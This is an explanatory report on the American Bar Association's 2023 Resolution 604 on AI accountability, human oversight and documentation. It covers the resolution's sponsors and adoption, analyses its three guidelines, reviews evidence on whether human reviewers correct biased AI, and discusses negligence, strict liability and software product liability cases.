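# ABA Resolution 604 (2023) on Accountability and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence

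## What is Resolution 604, who wrote it, and how was it received?

The American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* is a one-page policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that the association's House of Delegates adopted on 6 February 2023. It urges organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to keep their systems under human authority, oversight and control, to be accountable for the harm their use of AI causes unless they took reasonable measures against it, and to document the key decisions behind their systems. It also urges Congress, federal agencies, and state legislatures and regulators to follow these three guidelines in legislation and standards.

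The resolution comes with another 21 pages. The first thirteen are a report in which the sponsors explain the guidelines. The rest are an appendix of laws, cases and reading; a form with the sponsors' votes and contacts; and an executive summary. The sponsors use stronger language in the report than the House did in the resolution. They write that accountability and human control "are required", while the House adopted guidelines on what organizations "should" do.

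### What a vote of the House does

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association of lawyers, the largest in the world according to 2Civility's *Professionalism Takeaways From the ABA Midyear Meeting* (2023). It accredits law schools and publishes model rules of professional conduct, which each state may adopt, change or ignore. It does not license lawyers and has no authority over software companies.

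The House of Delegates, which had 591 members in February 2023 and meets twice a year, must approve a proposal before it becomes ABA policy, according to the American Bar Association's *ABA House adopts host of new policies, including support for ethics code* (2023), a news release from the day of the vote. Its power is limited even within the association. At the same meeting, the delegates refused to drop the admission-test requirement for law schools, but the council that accredits the schools has the final say.

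Once the House adopts a policy, the ABA's elected officers, staff and volunteer leaders may advocate it before legislators, courts or others, as Johnston explained in *2023 Midyear Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates* (2023), a report to fellow lawyers in Delaware, which he represents in the House. That August, Laurel Bellows, a past president of the ABA, urged delegates to back a later set of resolutions on cybersecurity, saying their support brought "the ability to lobby in Congress and the White House", according to the ABA Journal's *Annual Meeting* (2023) coverage. Resolution 604 therefore directly affects what the ABA may say in its own name, but it does not bind developers, legislatures or courts.

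The report is probably not ABA policy. Johnston describes policy as embodying "the substance of each resolution" and does not mention the reports. The document's layout fits that reading, since "Adopted by the House of Delegates" appears above the resolution and the report ends with the names of the people who submitted it. An ABA lobbyist can therefore present the three guidelines as the association's position. The report's examples, footnotes and lists of records carry less weight because they are the sponsors' account of their intent.

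### The sponsors

The ABA Cybersecurity Legal Task Force (the Task Force) submitted the resolution. Its co-chairs were Claudia Rast of the law firm Butzel Long and Maureen Kelly of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, as the Federalist Society's *ABA Adopts Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted. Four other ABA bodies co-sponsored it, and the form behind the report gives the date of each vote:

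| Body | Role | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tort Trial and Insurance Practice Section | co-sponsor | 16 November 2022 |
| Standing Committee on Law and National Security | co-sponsor | 19 November 2022 |
| Cybersecurity Legal Task Force | submitted the resolution | 2 December 2022 |
| Antitrust Law Section | co-sponsor | 2 December 2022 |
| Science and Technology Law Section | co-sponsor | 20 December 2022 |

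The Science and Technology Law Section (the Section) co-sponsored Resolution 604 but was not its author, and it was the last of the five bodies to vote. The Section is easily mistaken for the author because it proposed the ABA's first resolution on AI in 2019, and because Lucy Thomson, who presented Resolution 604 to the House, is one of its past chairs. Thomson was also a founding member of the Task Force and sat in the House as a delegate of the District of Columbia Bar.

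The document lists no individual drafters. Its two contacts are Thomson and Roland Trope, a New York lawyer. Thomson told the delegates that a broad group of AI experts from across the association had spent the past year developing the resolution, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023).

The dates partly support her account. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI a public topic that winter, on 30 November 2022. Two of the co-sponsors had already voted by then, so the resolution did not begin as a response to it. The report mentions ChatGPT in a footnote, as a risk to client confidentiality. The Task Force's usual subject influenced the report more. Alongside hiring software and consumer protection, the sponsors cite a federal audit of AI in weapons systems, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence,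 and the Defense Department's ethical principles.

The form also lists eleven ABA sections under "Referrals", including Business Law, Intellectual Property and Litigation. Two of them, the Section and the Tort Trial and Insurance Practice Section, became co-sponsors. The views of the other nine are not on record. The sponsors wrote "None" under minority views, which shows only that they had no dissent to report.

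### From lawyers to the makers of AI

Before Resolution 604, the ABA had two narrower policies on AI. In August 2019 the House approved Resolution 112, which the Section had proposed. LawSites' *ABA Votes to Urge Legal Profession to Address Emerging Legal and Ethical* (2019) reports that it urged courts and lawyers to address the legal and ethical issues of using AI "in the practice of law". The issues included bias, the explainability and transparency of automated decisions, and oversight of AI and its vendors. The Section's supporting report was also limited to legal practice, and covered how lawyers use AI, where bias arises, and how to control legal AI, according to Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI*.

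Resolution 700, from February 2022, dealt with pretrial risk assessments, which courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. The estimate can affect bail. The House urged governments not to use these tools unless the underlying data were transparent, public and validated to show the absence of bias, according to the ABA Journal's coverage of Resolution 604. The policy covered only government use of software in criminal cases.

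Resolution 604 is addressed to anyone who builds or uses AI, in any field. The sponsors presented it as consistent with the two earlier policies and answered "No" when the form asked whether a similar resolution had come before the House.

The clearest contrast is with comments that the Science and Technology Law Section of the American Bar Association (2019) sent on 10 June 2019 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST was planning how the government should take part in setting standards for AI. The Section wrote that "the technology and innovation lead must come from industry". It asked governments to limit mandatory requirements in favour of voluntary adoption and self-attestation (companies vouching for their own compliance), and advised NIST to show restraint in publishing positions that might turn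 into technical mandates. The comments were never ABA policy, and they carried a disclaimer, printed twice, that neither the House nor the ABA's Board of Governors had approved them.

The Section's 2019 comments anticipated Resolution 604's guidelines on human oversight and record-keeping. The Section asked that AI tools identify the source of their data and keep a secure audit trail, so that a person could tell whether a decision had been faulty. It also wanted software used for legal advice or judicial decisions to leave room for a human in the process. It did not propose a principle about who should answer when AI injures someone, or ask legislatures to write its recommendations into law. Resolution 604 does both. The Section had argued for voluntary standards in 2019, and three and a half years later it co-sponsored a resolution that calls for legislation. It would be too much to call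 this a reversal by the ABA, since the Section spoke only for itself in 2019 and was commenting on technical standards.

The House reuses resolution numbers from meeting to meeting. Resolution 700 on the February 2023 agenda, for example, was a proposal about shipping alcohol. The ABA avoids confusion by adding the year and meeting to its citations, as in 19A112 for the 2019 annual meeting and 22M700 for the 2022 midyear meeting. By that pattern, Resolution 604 is 23M604.

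### The debate and the vote

Three delegates are on record as speaking, all in favour. Thomson introduced the resolution by arguing that legal responsibility belongs with people and other legal entities and should not pass "to a computer or to an algorithm". She added that good records would help courts resolve disputes. Bellows told the delegates that keeping up with AI was part of their responsibility as lawyers, and called the resolution a prime example of why the House matters to every citizen. The ABA Journal reported both speeches.

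Al Harvey, of the Senior Lawyers Division, made a more practical case, in remarks reported by the Federalist Society. He said that law professors were struggling with students who used ChatGPT, and that legal services organizations were trying to bring AI into their work for clients. Lawmakers would soon be writing rules, he said, and the ABA needed a policy in order "to have a seat at the table". The guidelines never mention legal education or legal practice, where his examples came from, but a House vote does give the ABA a policy, which was his reason for voting yes. When the ABA's president created a separate task force on AI that summer, the Federalist Society's *ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2023) described it as an answer to Harvey's challenge.

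Thomson's author biography describes the vote as unanimous. The American Bar Association's *House of Delegates Resolutions* (2023), a web page that tracked the meeting, lists the resolution as "Adopted" without a vote count. A unanimous vote is plausible but would not mean much by itself, because the House adopted 27 of the 32 items on that page in a one-day session. Sponsors withdrew four others, and one failed. In *ABA Midyear Report*, Shirts (2023) told Idaho's lawyers about spirited debates on law school admission tests and an ethics code for the Supreme Court, but did not mention AI. The ABA's news release that day did not mention it either.

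### Did the ABA ask anything of the courts?

The one-sentence summary on the same web page has caused some confusion about the resolution's content. In it, the ABA urges "the Courts", along with legislatures and agencies, to follow the guidelines in "legal decisions" as well as in legislation and standards. The adopted text contains neither phrase. Readers who relied on the summary repeated the error, including the law firm BCLP, whose notice *Partner Serves Third Year as Delegate in the American Bar Association's House* (2023) included courts and legal decisions in its description of the resolution a week after the vote.

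The most likely explanation is that the summary is based on an earlier draft. The page opens by saying that the House "will meet Feb. 6", so ABA staff evidently wrote the summaries beforehand and added the results later. The sponsors were still editing in the week before the vote. The report cites a newspaper article of 31 January 2023 and the final version of NIST's risk management framework, also from that January, while the appendix still lists the framework's second draft from August 2022. The report's restatement of the closing clause omits the courts, as the resolution does.

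That does not prove that anyone deleted the words, let alone that delegates did so on the floor. The web page marks four other resolutions "Adopted as Revised" and this one "Adopted", and neither the ABA Journal nor the Federalist Society mentions an amendment. Only the version the sponsors first filed could settle whether the words were deleted.

The difference matters somewhat because American judges make much of the law on who pays for accidental harm, case by case. A request that courts follow the accountability guideline in their decisions would have invited them to adopt it as law without waiting for a statute. The adopted resolution does not include such a request, but on the form the sponsors encouraged the ABA to use the resolution in amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case.

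### First reactions

The most favorable response came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington that campaigns against harmful uses of AI. EPIC's *American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), published two days after the vote, singled out the appeal to lawmakers as the most significant part. That is a fair choice, since companies can decide whether to follow guidelines addressed to them. The resolution does not impose liability, although EPIC's statement that the new policy was "holding individuals and organizations" accountable could suggest that it does. Someone injured by an AI system cannot sue under Resolution 604 and would need to rely on a statute or an existing rule of law that a court accepts.

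The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organization, covered the resolution on its blog in July 2023. The post was neutral in tone and noted that the ABA had moved from addressing AI in legal practice to addressing how technology organizations design and deploy it. But it misstated the second guideline. Its summary said developers should "include accountability measures" if they have not taken reasonable steps to mitigate harm, which makes accountability sound like a product feature. Under the resolution, people and organizations are accountable for the consequences of their use of AI. The summary's wording also appears in a notice to Maryland lawyers, MSBA's *ABA Guidelines for AI That Maryland Lawyers Should Know*.

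These early notices are announcements written mostly for lawyers. None argues against the resolution or works through how the guidelines would apply to an actual injury. The intended readership seems to have influenced how the notices describe the resolution. MSBA said it was written for "lawyers, firms, vendors, software developers" and others with a stake in AI. 2Civility described the guidelines as concerning AI "in the legal profession", which fits Resolution 112 much better than Resolution 604.

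The sponsors are partly to blame for that misreading, because they open the executive summary by promising guidance for "the legal system and its participants, including attorneys". But in a footnote to the report, they say the resolution does not purport to alter lawyers' obligations under the rules of professional conduct. Those obligations already covered the use of AI, as the Section had set out in its 2019 comments. Lawyers must understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use, protect their clients' information when a vendor handles it, and supervise the work that software produces for them. Resolution 604 does apply to law firms that use AI, on the same terms as hospitals or banks.

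## What do the three guidelines ask for, and how does the report justify them?

Under guideline 1, Developers should keep their AI systems "subject to human authority, oversight, and control". The American Bar Association uses the capitalized term "Developers" for developers, integrators, suppliers and operators. A company that buys a finished product and runs it is presumably an operator, so the guideline applies to it as well as to the firm that wrote the software.

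Guideline 2 makes responsible people and organizations accountable for the harm their use of AI causes, unless they took reasonable measures to mitigate it. Under Guideline 3, Developers should ensure the "transparency and traceability" of their systems by documenting key decisions about the design and risk of their data sets, procedures and outcomes, "while protecting associated intellectual property".

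In the last clause, the ABA asks federal and state lawmakers and regulators to apply the same guidelines when they write laws and standards on AI, but it endorses no particular bill. The clause leaves out cities, although the sponsors cite a New York City law on hiring software among recent efforts to stop AI from breaking anti-discrimination laws. Resolution 700, from a year earlier, had also named local, territorial and tribal governments.

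### The sponsors' argument

The sponsors first list decisions that AI already influences: who gets a job interview, a loan or an apartment, whether a court considers a defendant likely to reoffend, and how a car moves through traffic. They argue that human accountability is more important because machine-learning systems find patterns in data without explicit instructions from a person.

The report gives two examples of AI failures. Amazon abandoned a program for reviewing résumés after discovering that it discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. The program had been trained on data about the company's existing employees, who were mostly men. Researchers also found that commercial facial analysis programs had an error rate of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women.

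The case for guideline 3 is that people who lose a job or a benefit because of an AI system often learn only that a computer processed the decision, and they cannot contest reasons they never see. Courts also cannot settle a dispute about a system if nobody recorded how it came to work as it does. The sponsors write that the resolution solves this "by specifying the essential information" that Developers must include, but the resolution mentions only "key decisions" and leaves the specifics to the report.

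The case for guideline 1 is weaker. The sponsors cite "widespread recognition" that humans should oversee important AI systems, but no evidence that human overseers catch those systems' errors. In their Amazon example, people did stop a faulty system, but they cancelled the whole project rather than correcting its rankings one at a time.

### What the sponsors borrowed

The sponsors draw most of the ideas from existing principles. They take the statement "Accountability presupposes transparency", which links two of their themes, from NIST's risk management framework. They take their account of transparency from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, along with the principle that those who develop, deploy or operate AI should answer for its proper functioning. Their account of traceability follows the Defense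 Department's ethical principles, under which the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

The report also cites company principles. Microsoft's state that people should be accountable for AI systems. Google's come closest to guideline 1, with a promise that its AI will be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". The sponsors also cite a review in which 73 of 84 sets of AI principles included transparency. These sources show that the resolution was well within the mainstream, but they are weaker support for the clause addressed to lawmakers, because a company can easily endorse a principle that nobody will enforce.

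The report quotes two passages that tie obligations to the stakes involved, but the guidelines themselves don't. NIST advises developers to adjust their transparency and accountability practices when life or liberty is at stake, and the OECD wants disclosure in proportion to the importance of the interaction. Read literally, the guidelines ask the same of a company that filters spam and one that advises judges on bail. Any legislature that follows them would have to decide which systems matter enough to regulate.

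### Transparency and traceability

The sponsors treat transparency as a duty to the people an AI system affects. These people should know when they are dealing with AI, understand the result, and be able to challenge it where appropriate. For example, a bank is transparent in this sense if it tells a loan applicant that software scored her request and which facts lowered the score.

Traceability is for people who need to examine the system itself, such as engineers, auditors and courts. It requires a full account of where the data came from and how the developer turned them into a working product. The sponsors want developers to record this at the time of each decision, using automated tools where they exist. Without these records, the bank could give its applicant a clear explanation and still not know why its model penalizes people who recently moved house.

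Traceability is useful in practice because it allows root cause analysis, a method the sponsors take from internal auditing. After a failure, investigators establish what happened, use the records to find out why, and change the process to prevent it from happening again. Without records, they can see that a system treats one group worse, but they may be unable to tell whether the cause is the training data, the design or the way a customer used the product.

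Guideline 3 calls for both transparency and traceability but names only documentation as the means to achieve them, which blurs the useful distinction between the two. Documentation alone does not ensure transparency, because a company can document every decision thoroughly without showing the records to anyone.

### The records, applied to a hiring tool

The sponsors list seven kinds of decision to document. Suppose a retailer buys résumé-scoring software and turns down a woman who applied to manage a warehouse. The table applies the sponsors' headings to her case.

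| Record | What it would contain | What her lawyer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Business purpose | What the retailer wanted from the tool, how far recruiters rely on the score, and who controls inputs and outputs | Did a person make this decision, or did the score settle it? |
| Data | Types, quantities and sources of the résumés used for training | Did the tool learn from a workforce with few women? |
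| AI risk assessment | The biases and hazardous uses that the vendor considered | Did anyone foresee this problem? |
| Cybersecurity | Risks of unauthorized access to the model or its data | Could someone have tampered with the scores? |
| Design and development | Key trade-offs, and reviews of the code and model | Did the vendor reject a fairer design, and why? |
| Testing | Who tested the tool, what errors they saw, and what they corrected | Did women score lower in tests, and did anyone act on it? |
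| Deployment | No details in the report; sensibly, the version in use, the cut-off score and a log of results | What happened to this application? |

The records are most useful together. If the business file shows that recruiters open only the 20 best-scoring applications, the data file shows ten years of mostly male hires, and the test file shows an uncorrected gap between men and women, the lawyer has a plausible root cause and the start of a discrimination claim. The same files could also clear the vendor, because balanced data and clean test results would suggest another cause, perhaps the retailer's cut-off score.

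The most serious gap in the list is under deployment, where the sponsors give only the word itself and a general instruction to respond promptly to risks. The retailer turned the applicant down at this stage, and her lawyer would want her score, the cut-off that day, and the name of anyone who looked at her résumé. A footnote on traceability mentions the outcomes of algorithms and the decisions people base on them, so the sponsors may have had such records in mind. But a vendor could document all its design choices under guideline 3 without keeping any record of individual applicants. The sponsors also do not say whether the vendor or the retailer should keep the records, or for how long.

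### Could the intellectual property proviso defeat disclosure?

The words "while protecting associated intellectual property" cause difficulty only when somebody asks to see the company's records. The sponsors quote the OECD's view that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary data sets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand a result. On that reading, the vendor would keep its code private but still explain how the tool reached its score.

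A vendor could use the proviso much more broadly, to claim that its data sources, design trade-offs and test results are all trade secrets. These are among the records the applicant's lawyer needs most. The resolution has no rule for deciding between the vendor's interest in secrecy and the applicant's interest in seeing the records. The House took a firmer position in the earlier Resolution 700, where it wanted the data underlying pretrial risk assessments made public.

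The proviso would probably not prevent disclosure in a lawsuit. The resolution is not law, and American judges can order a company to hand over trade secrets while limiting who may see them. The proviso matters more before a lawsuit, when an applicant is trying to find out whether she has a case. If a legislature copied guideline 3 word for word, vendors could cite the statute as a reason to refuse disclosure.

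New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the audit is public, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models. Applicants can then learn how a tool treats different groups without seeing its code. The sponsors cited this law, but the resolution does not call for audits.

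### What counts as human oversight?

A more basic problem with Guideline 1 is that neither the resolution nor the report defines human oversight, a phrase specialists use for very different arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

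For the retailer, these could mean a recruiter who reads every résumé the software rejects, a manager who watches for odd results, or an executive who looks at hiring figures once a year. The retailer could say in each case that its tool was subject to human authority, but only the recruiter would give the applicant's résumé a second look.

The sponsors come closest to a definition under the business heading of their list, where they mention "human control over the selection of inputs and generation of outputs", but that would still fit all three arrangements. A later summary in the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* describes the policy as requiring "meaningful" human authority. That word does not appear in the resolution and would also need a definition.

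The guideline cannot sensibly mean that a person must approve every decision. The sponsors note that AI works much faster than people do, and they list self-driving cars among its uses. In February 2023 they wrote that such cars were still being tested, and forecast that geo-fenced ones, which drive only within a defined area, would be on the market within five to ten years (2028 to 2033).

The forecast was too cautious, at least for taxis. By September 2026, Waymo had opened its driverless robotaxi service to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo is still adding territory, and in October it announced nearly 250 square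 miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). If "on the market" meant cars that people can buy, a taxi service does not show whether the forecast was too cautious.

Nobody approves each turn that a Waymo robotaxi makes, but people can still take the cars off the road. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The power to stop a system is a form of human authority, and it may be the most important one for fast-moving machines, but it does much less for someone whom a hiring tool has already rejected.

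### Does human oversight improve decisions?

The best-known argument against relying on human reviewers predates the resolution and comes from Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

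Green drew on research into automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Green also reported a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

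Green's second objection is that oversight policies can make things worse by reassuring the public about faulty tools and letting vendors and agencies blame the junior employee who clicked "approve". This should worry the sponsors, who wanted to keep responsibility with the organizations behind AI. However, Green was writing about government and about human judgment in particular decisions, so his argument does not count against a power to shut a system down. He favored oversight by institutions, in which an agency must publish evidence that an algorithm and its human reviewers work well together, and win public approval, before using the algorithm.

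More recent experiments on hiring mostly support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés in 1,526 scenarios, choosing three of five candidates to interview. The researchers matched the main candidates' qualifications and varied their apparent race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were still vulnerable to the bias even when they thought the advice was poor. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13% more often, so preparation may help somewhat.

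These jobs were hypothetical, and the candidates were so similar that the AI's advice may have served as a tie-breaker. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested professionals with money at stake. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some staff had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and favored men and Germans.

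Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and the discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. Without AI, they had slightly preferred women. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, which guideline 1 does not offer. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

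The strongest evidence for oversight comes from real recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. It divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top recommendations alone, 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the AI, and 0.854 for recruiters who checked its list and then searched for themselves.

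Most of the benefit came from the recruiters' own searching. The candidates they picked from the AI's list scored 0.791, slightly worse than those recruiters chose without AI, while the candidates they found afterwards scored 0.876. This suggests employers should ask recruiters to look for candidates independently instead of only approving or rejecting what the software offers. However, recruiters decided for themselves when to consult the AI, often based on how difficult the job was, so the groups of searches may have differed in other ways. The comparison also used all available résumés and did not adjust for qualifications.

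The sponsors could reply that a one-page resolution for every industry has to be general. A hospital, a carmaker and an employer need different kinds of oversight, and the clause addressed to lawmakers leaves room for rules that provide them. The European Union's AI Act already contains such rules. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it requires the people overseeing a hiring system to look beyond the system's accuracy and protect applicants' fundamental rights. They would have to apply EU discrimination law even if the vendor's own statistical test of fairness supported the opposite conclusion.

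Green agrees with this reply that a standard can properly depend on context, but he adds that at least some part of the oversight must improve results. This seems right, and the sponsors could have met the condition without writing rules for each industry. They could have asked Developers to test whether their human reviewers catch errors, and to keep the results with the other records. They also had a more detailed model in the EU's draft AI Act, which their appendix lists. By Green's account, the European Commission, in its 2021 proposal for that law, already expected human overseers to have the competence and authority to override the system. Guideline 1 gives a legislature a goal but little help in choosing how to reach it, and a company that wants to comply today can choose the cheapest way.

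## Does the accountability guideline work as a rule of liability?

Guideline 2 is the part of the resolution closest to a rule a court could apply. Its exception for those who "have taken reasonable measures to mitigate against that harm or injury" makes it resemble negligence, the usual American rule for accidents, under which people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The guideline works as a statement that this rule should cover AI, but it is not a complete rule of liability because the House left open several points that could decide a lawsuit.

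### Who is accountable, and for what?

Guidelines 1 and 3 apply to Developers, but guideline 2 applies to "responsible individuals and organizations", a phrase the American Bar Association never defines. If it means people who are legally responsible, the guideline is circular. The sponsors more likely meant whoever is in charge of a system, since the report refers to "the humans and enterprises with responsibility for these AI systems".

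Several parties could still be accountable when a hospital's software makes an error in assessing a patient, including the company that built it, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who relied on it. The guideline covers harm from people's "actions" as well as their use of AI, so the software company is probably accountable for a bad design even if it never treats a patient. But the House did not explain how to divide liability among them.

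"Legally cognizable" harm is harm for which a court can grant a remedy, such as a physical injury or unlawful discrimination, so the guideline adds no new grounds for a lawsuit. But accountability is broader than liability, because such harm is only one of the "consequences" it includes. An employer whose software rejects good applicants for foolish but lawful reasons might owe them an explanation but not compensation.

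The exception is loosely worded. To "mitigate" harm is to make it less severe, so good medical care after an accident could count even if the hospital did nothing to prevent the accident. The ABA Journal paraphrased the exception as reasonable steps "to prevent" harm, which is narrower and closer to what a court would normally ask. The House also did not say whether an organization must take every reasonable measure or only some. A hospital could train its staff well, which is reasonable, but still not buy a cheap safeguard that any careful hospital would have bought.

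### Negligence and strict liability: a worked example

The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it mostly to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Its mistakes injure two patients a year at a cost of $500,000 each, so the expected loss is $1,000,000. Having a nurse check the tool's decisions would cost $300,000 and prevent 60% of the loss, or $600,000. The check saves twice what it costs, so a reasonable hospital would pay for it.

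| Rule | Human check? | Hospital's yearly cost | Loss left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | Yes | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability | No | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $700,000 | $0 |

The hospital saves money by adding the check under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, and apparently under guideline 2, the injured patients bear the remaining $400,000. Under strict liability, the hospital pays it, or the tool's maker does if the law makes the maker liable.

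The table assumes that patients can prove their cases. Under negligence, a patient must show that the lack of a check more likely than not caused the injury. A patient can meet that standard if the check prevents 60% of injuries. A check that prevents 40% would still be worth $300,000, but a patient with only that statistic would probably lose, and the careless hospital might pay nothing.

The best argument for negligence is that strict liability could discourage the use of a safer tool. For example, nurses working without AI might injure three patients a year despite taking reasonable care. If strict liability applied only to AI, the hospital would pay nothing for those injuries but $400,000 for the ones the tool caused. It would then have a financial reason to use nurses without AI, even though that was more dangerous.

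One argument for strict liability is that patients did not choose the tool and can rarely absorb a $500,000 loss, while the hospital and the maker can insure against it and spread the cost over everyone the tool serves. Strict liability also rewards improvements that outsiders can't see. If a $100,000 change to the software would halve the remaining harm, a maker that had to pay for that harm would save $200,000 by making the change. Under negligence, the maker has the same incentive only if an injured patient could find out about the change and convince a court that a reasonable company would have made it. This is a particular problem with AI because the maker usually knows far more about possible improvements than patients or judges do.

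The sponsors never discuss strict liability, so they give no reason for leaving the $400,000 with the patients.

### Who must prove reasonable care, and what does it excuse?

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless. The word "unless" in guideline 2 suggests instead that the patient proves the harm and the hospital must then prove that it took care. The House did not say which it meant. Which side has the burden of proof could decide many AI cases, because the hospital and the vendor hold the test results and logs. The records that guideline 3 calls for would help a court under either approach, but if they are missing, the side with the burden will probably lose.

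Guideline 2 also leaves unclear whether reasonable care ends all accountability or only the duty to pay damages. Read literally, it ends all accountability, so a hospital that had paid for the nurse's check would owe an injured patient neither money nor an explanation. The sponsors almost certainly did not want this, since they recommend investigating the root cause of failures. The accountability principles they quote from other organizations have no such exception. Under Australia's, for example, the people responsible for each phase of an AI system should be "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes". A legislature should limit the exception to damages and require even careful organizations to explain and correct what went wrong.

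### Can the algorithm take the blame?

Thomson told the House that legal responsibility should not pass to a computer or an algorithm. The resolution at most implies this, by making only individuals and organizations accountable, though the sponsors say the resolution "states" it.

The report defends the guideline by arguing that a defendant must have a legal status that allows others to sue it, as people and corporations do. Robots and algorithms lack that status because they are property. The sponsors cite Roger Michalski's 2018 law review article "How to Sue a Robot" on this point. The report concludes that people and corporations must answer for the harm that AI systems cause.

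This describes current law well, but the fact that nobody can sue an algorithm does not establish that somebody else must pay. The sponsors' exception sometimes leaves nobody liable. Legislatures could also give AI systems legal status, as they have done for corporations.

A more practical objection to holding an AI system liable is that it has no money. A patient who won a case against it would collect nothing unless the law made its owner fund it, and then the owner would be paying anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warned that legal personhood for AI could let those who profited from developing it avoid liability.

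### What about companies that supply the underlying model?

Many AI products are built on another company's model. In footnote 28 of the report, the sponsors say that the component part doctrine "would apply" to such arrangements. Under this doctrine, a company that supplies a sound component does not have to pay when the finished product injures someone because of a flaw elsewhere in it.

Suppose the triage tool's maker built it on a general-purpose language model. The doctrine would protect the model's developer if the model summarized patients' symptoms correctly and the toolmaker set the threshold for an emergency too high, but not if the model was defective and left chest pain out of its summaries.

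It is hard to decide when a general-purpose model is defective. A manufacturer can test a bolt against a stated load, but a language model has no single purpose, and even a good one makes mistakes. An error rate of one omitted symptom per 10,000 summaries might be excellent for drafting letters but unacceptable in an emergency room. The developer could argue that the model worked as documented and that the toolmaker should have tested it for medical use. The toolmaker could answer that it had no way to inspect the model's training. The footnote does not settle this dispute. It also omits a common exception to the doctrine for suppliers that take a substantial part in fitting their component into the finished product. A model developer might do this by helping a customer adapt its model.

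The doctrine makes sense when the toolmaker knows more about the final use and can control it. But a few companies supply models to many others, so a broad reading of the doctrine could protect the businesses best able to fix a fault that appears in hundreds of products.

### The factory robot case

The sponsors' appendix includes only one court decision, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a plant that made trailer hitches. On 7 July 2015 she was working on an assembly line divided into separate robot zones when a robot got stuck on the other side of a low wall. Safety rules required her to leave by the door and press a button to shut down the next zone. She instead climbed over the wall into a zone that was still running. Sensors there apparently registered an empty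 slot, and a robot from a third zone brought in a new part and crushed her head.

Within hours, new programming shut down the whole line whenever anyone opened a door. Her husband William argued that the line should have worked that way from the start. He sued Prodomax, which had designed and built the line, and Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered it. He wanted to bring an ordinary negligence claim because Michigan's product liability statute caps damages.

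Judge Hala Jarbou ruled that the programming was a product, or at least part of the line's design. William Holbrook could therefore sue only under the statute, and the cap applied. She dismissed Flex-N-Gate, which was neither a manufacturer nor a seller of the line. But she let the product claims against Prodomax go ahead, rejecting its argument that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. Prodomax had installed the walls partly to stop workers from climbing between zones. The case settled during the trial, according to a news headline in the sponsors' appendix, so there was no verdict on whether the original programming was defective.

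*Holbrook* only weakly supports a rule about AI. The line's controller followed instructions that people had written, and nobody suggested that the robot should be held responsible for the death. The robots' manufacturer had left the case by agreement, so Jarbou did not have to consider the component part doctrine.

In *Holbrook*, classifying the software as a product limited what the family could recover, although people who want to help accident victims often argue for that classification because strict liability may then apply. The classification was unusual, since courts had largely found that software was not a product, according to Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022). A legislature that adopted guideline 2 would still need to decide whether software is a product.

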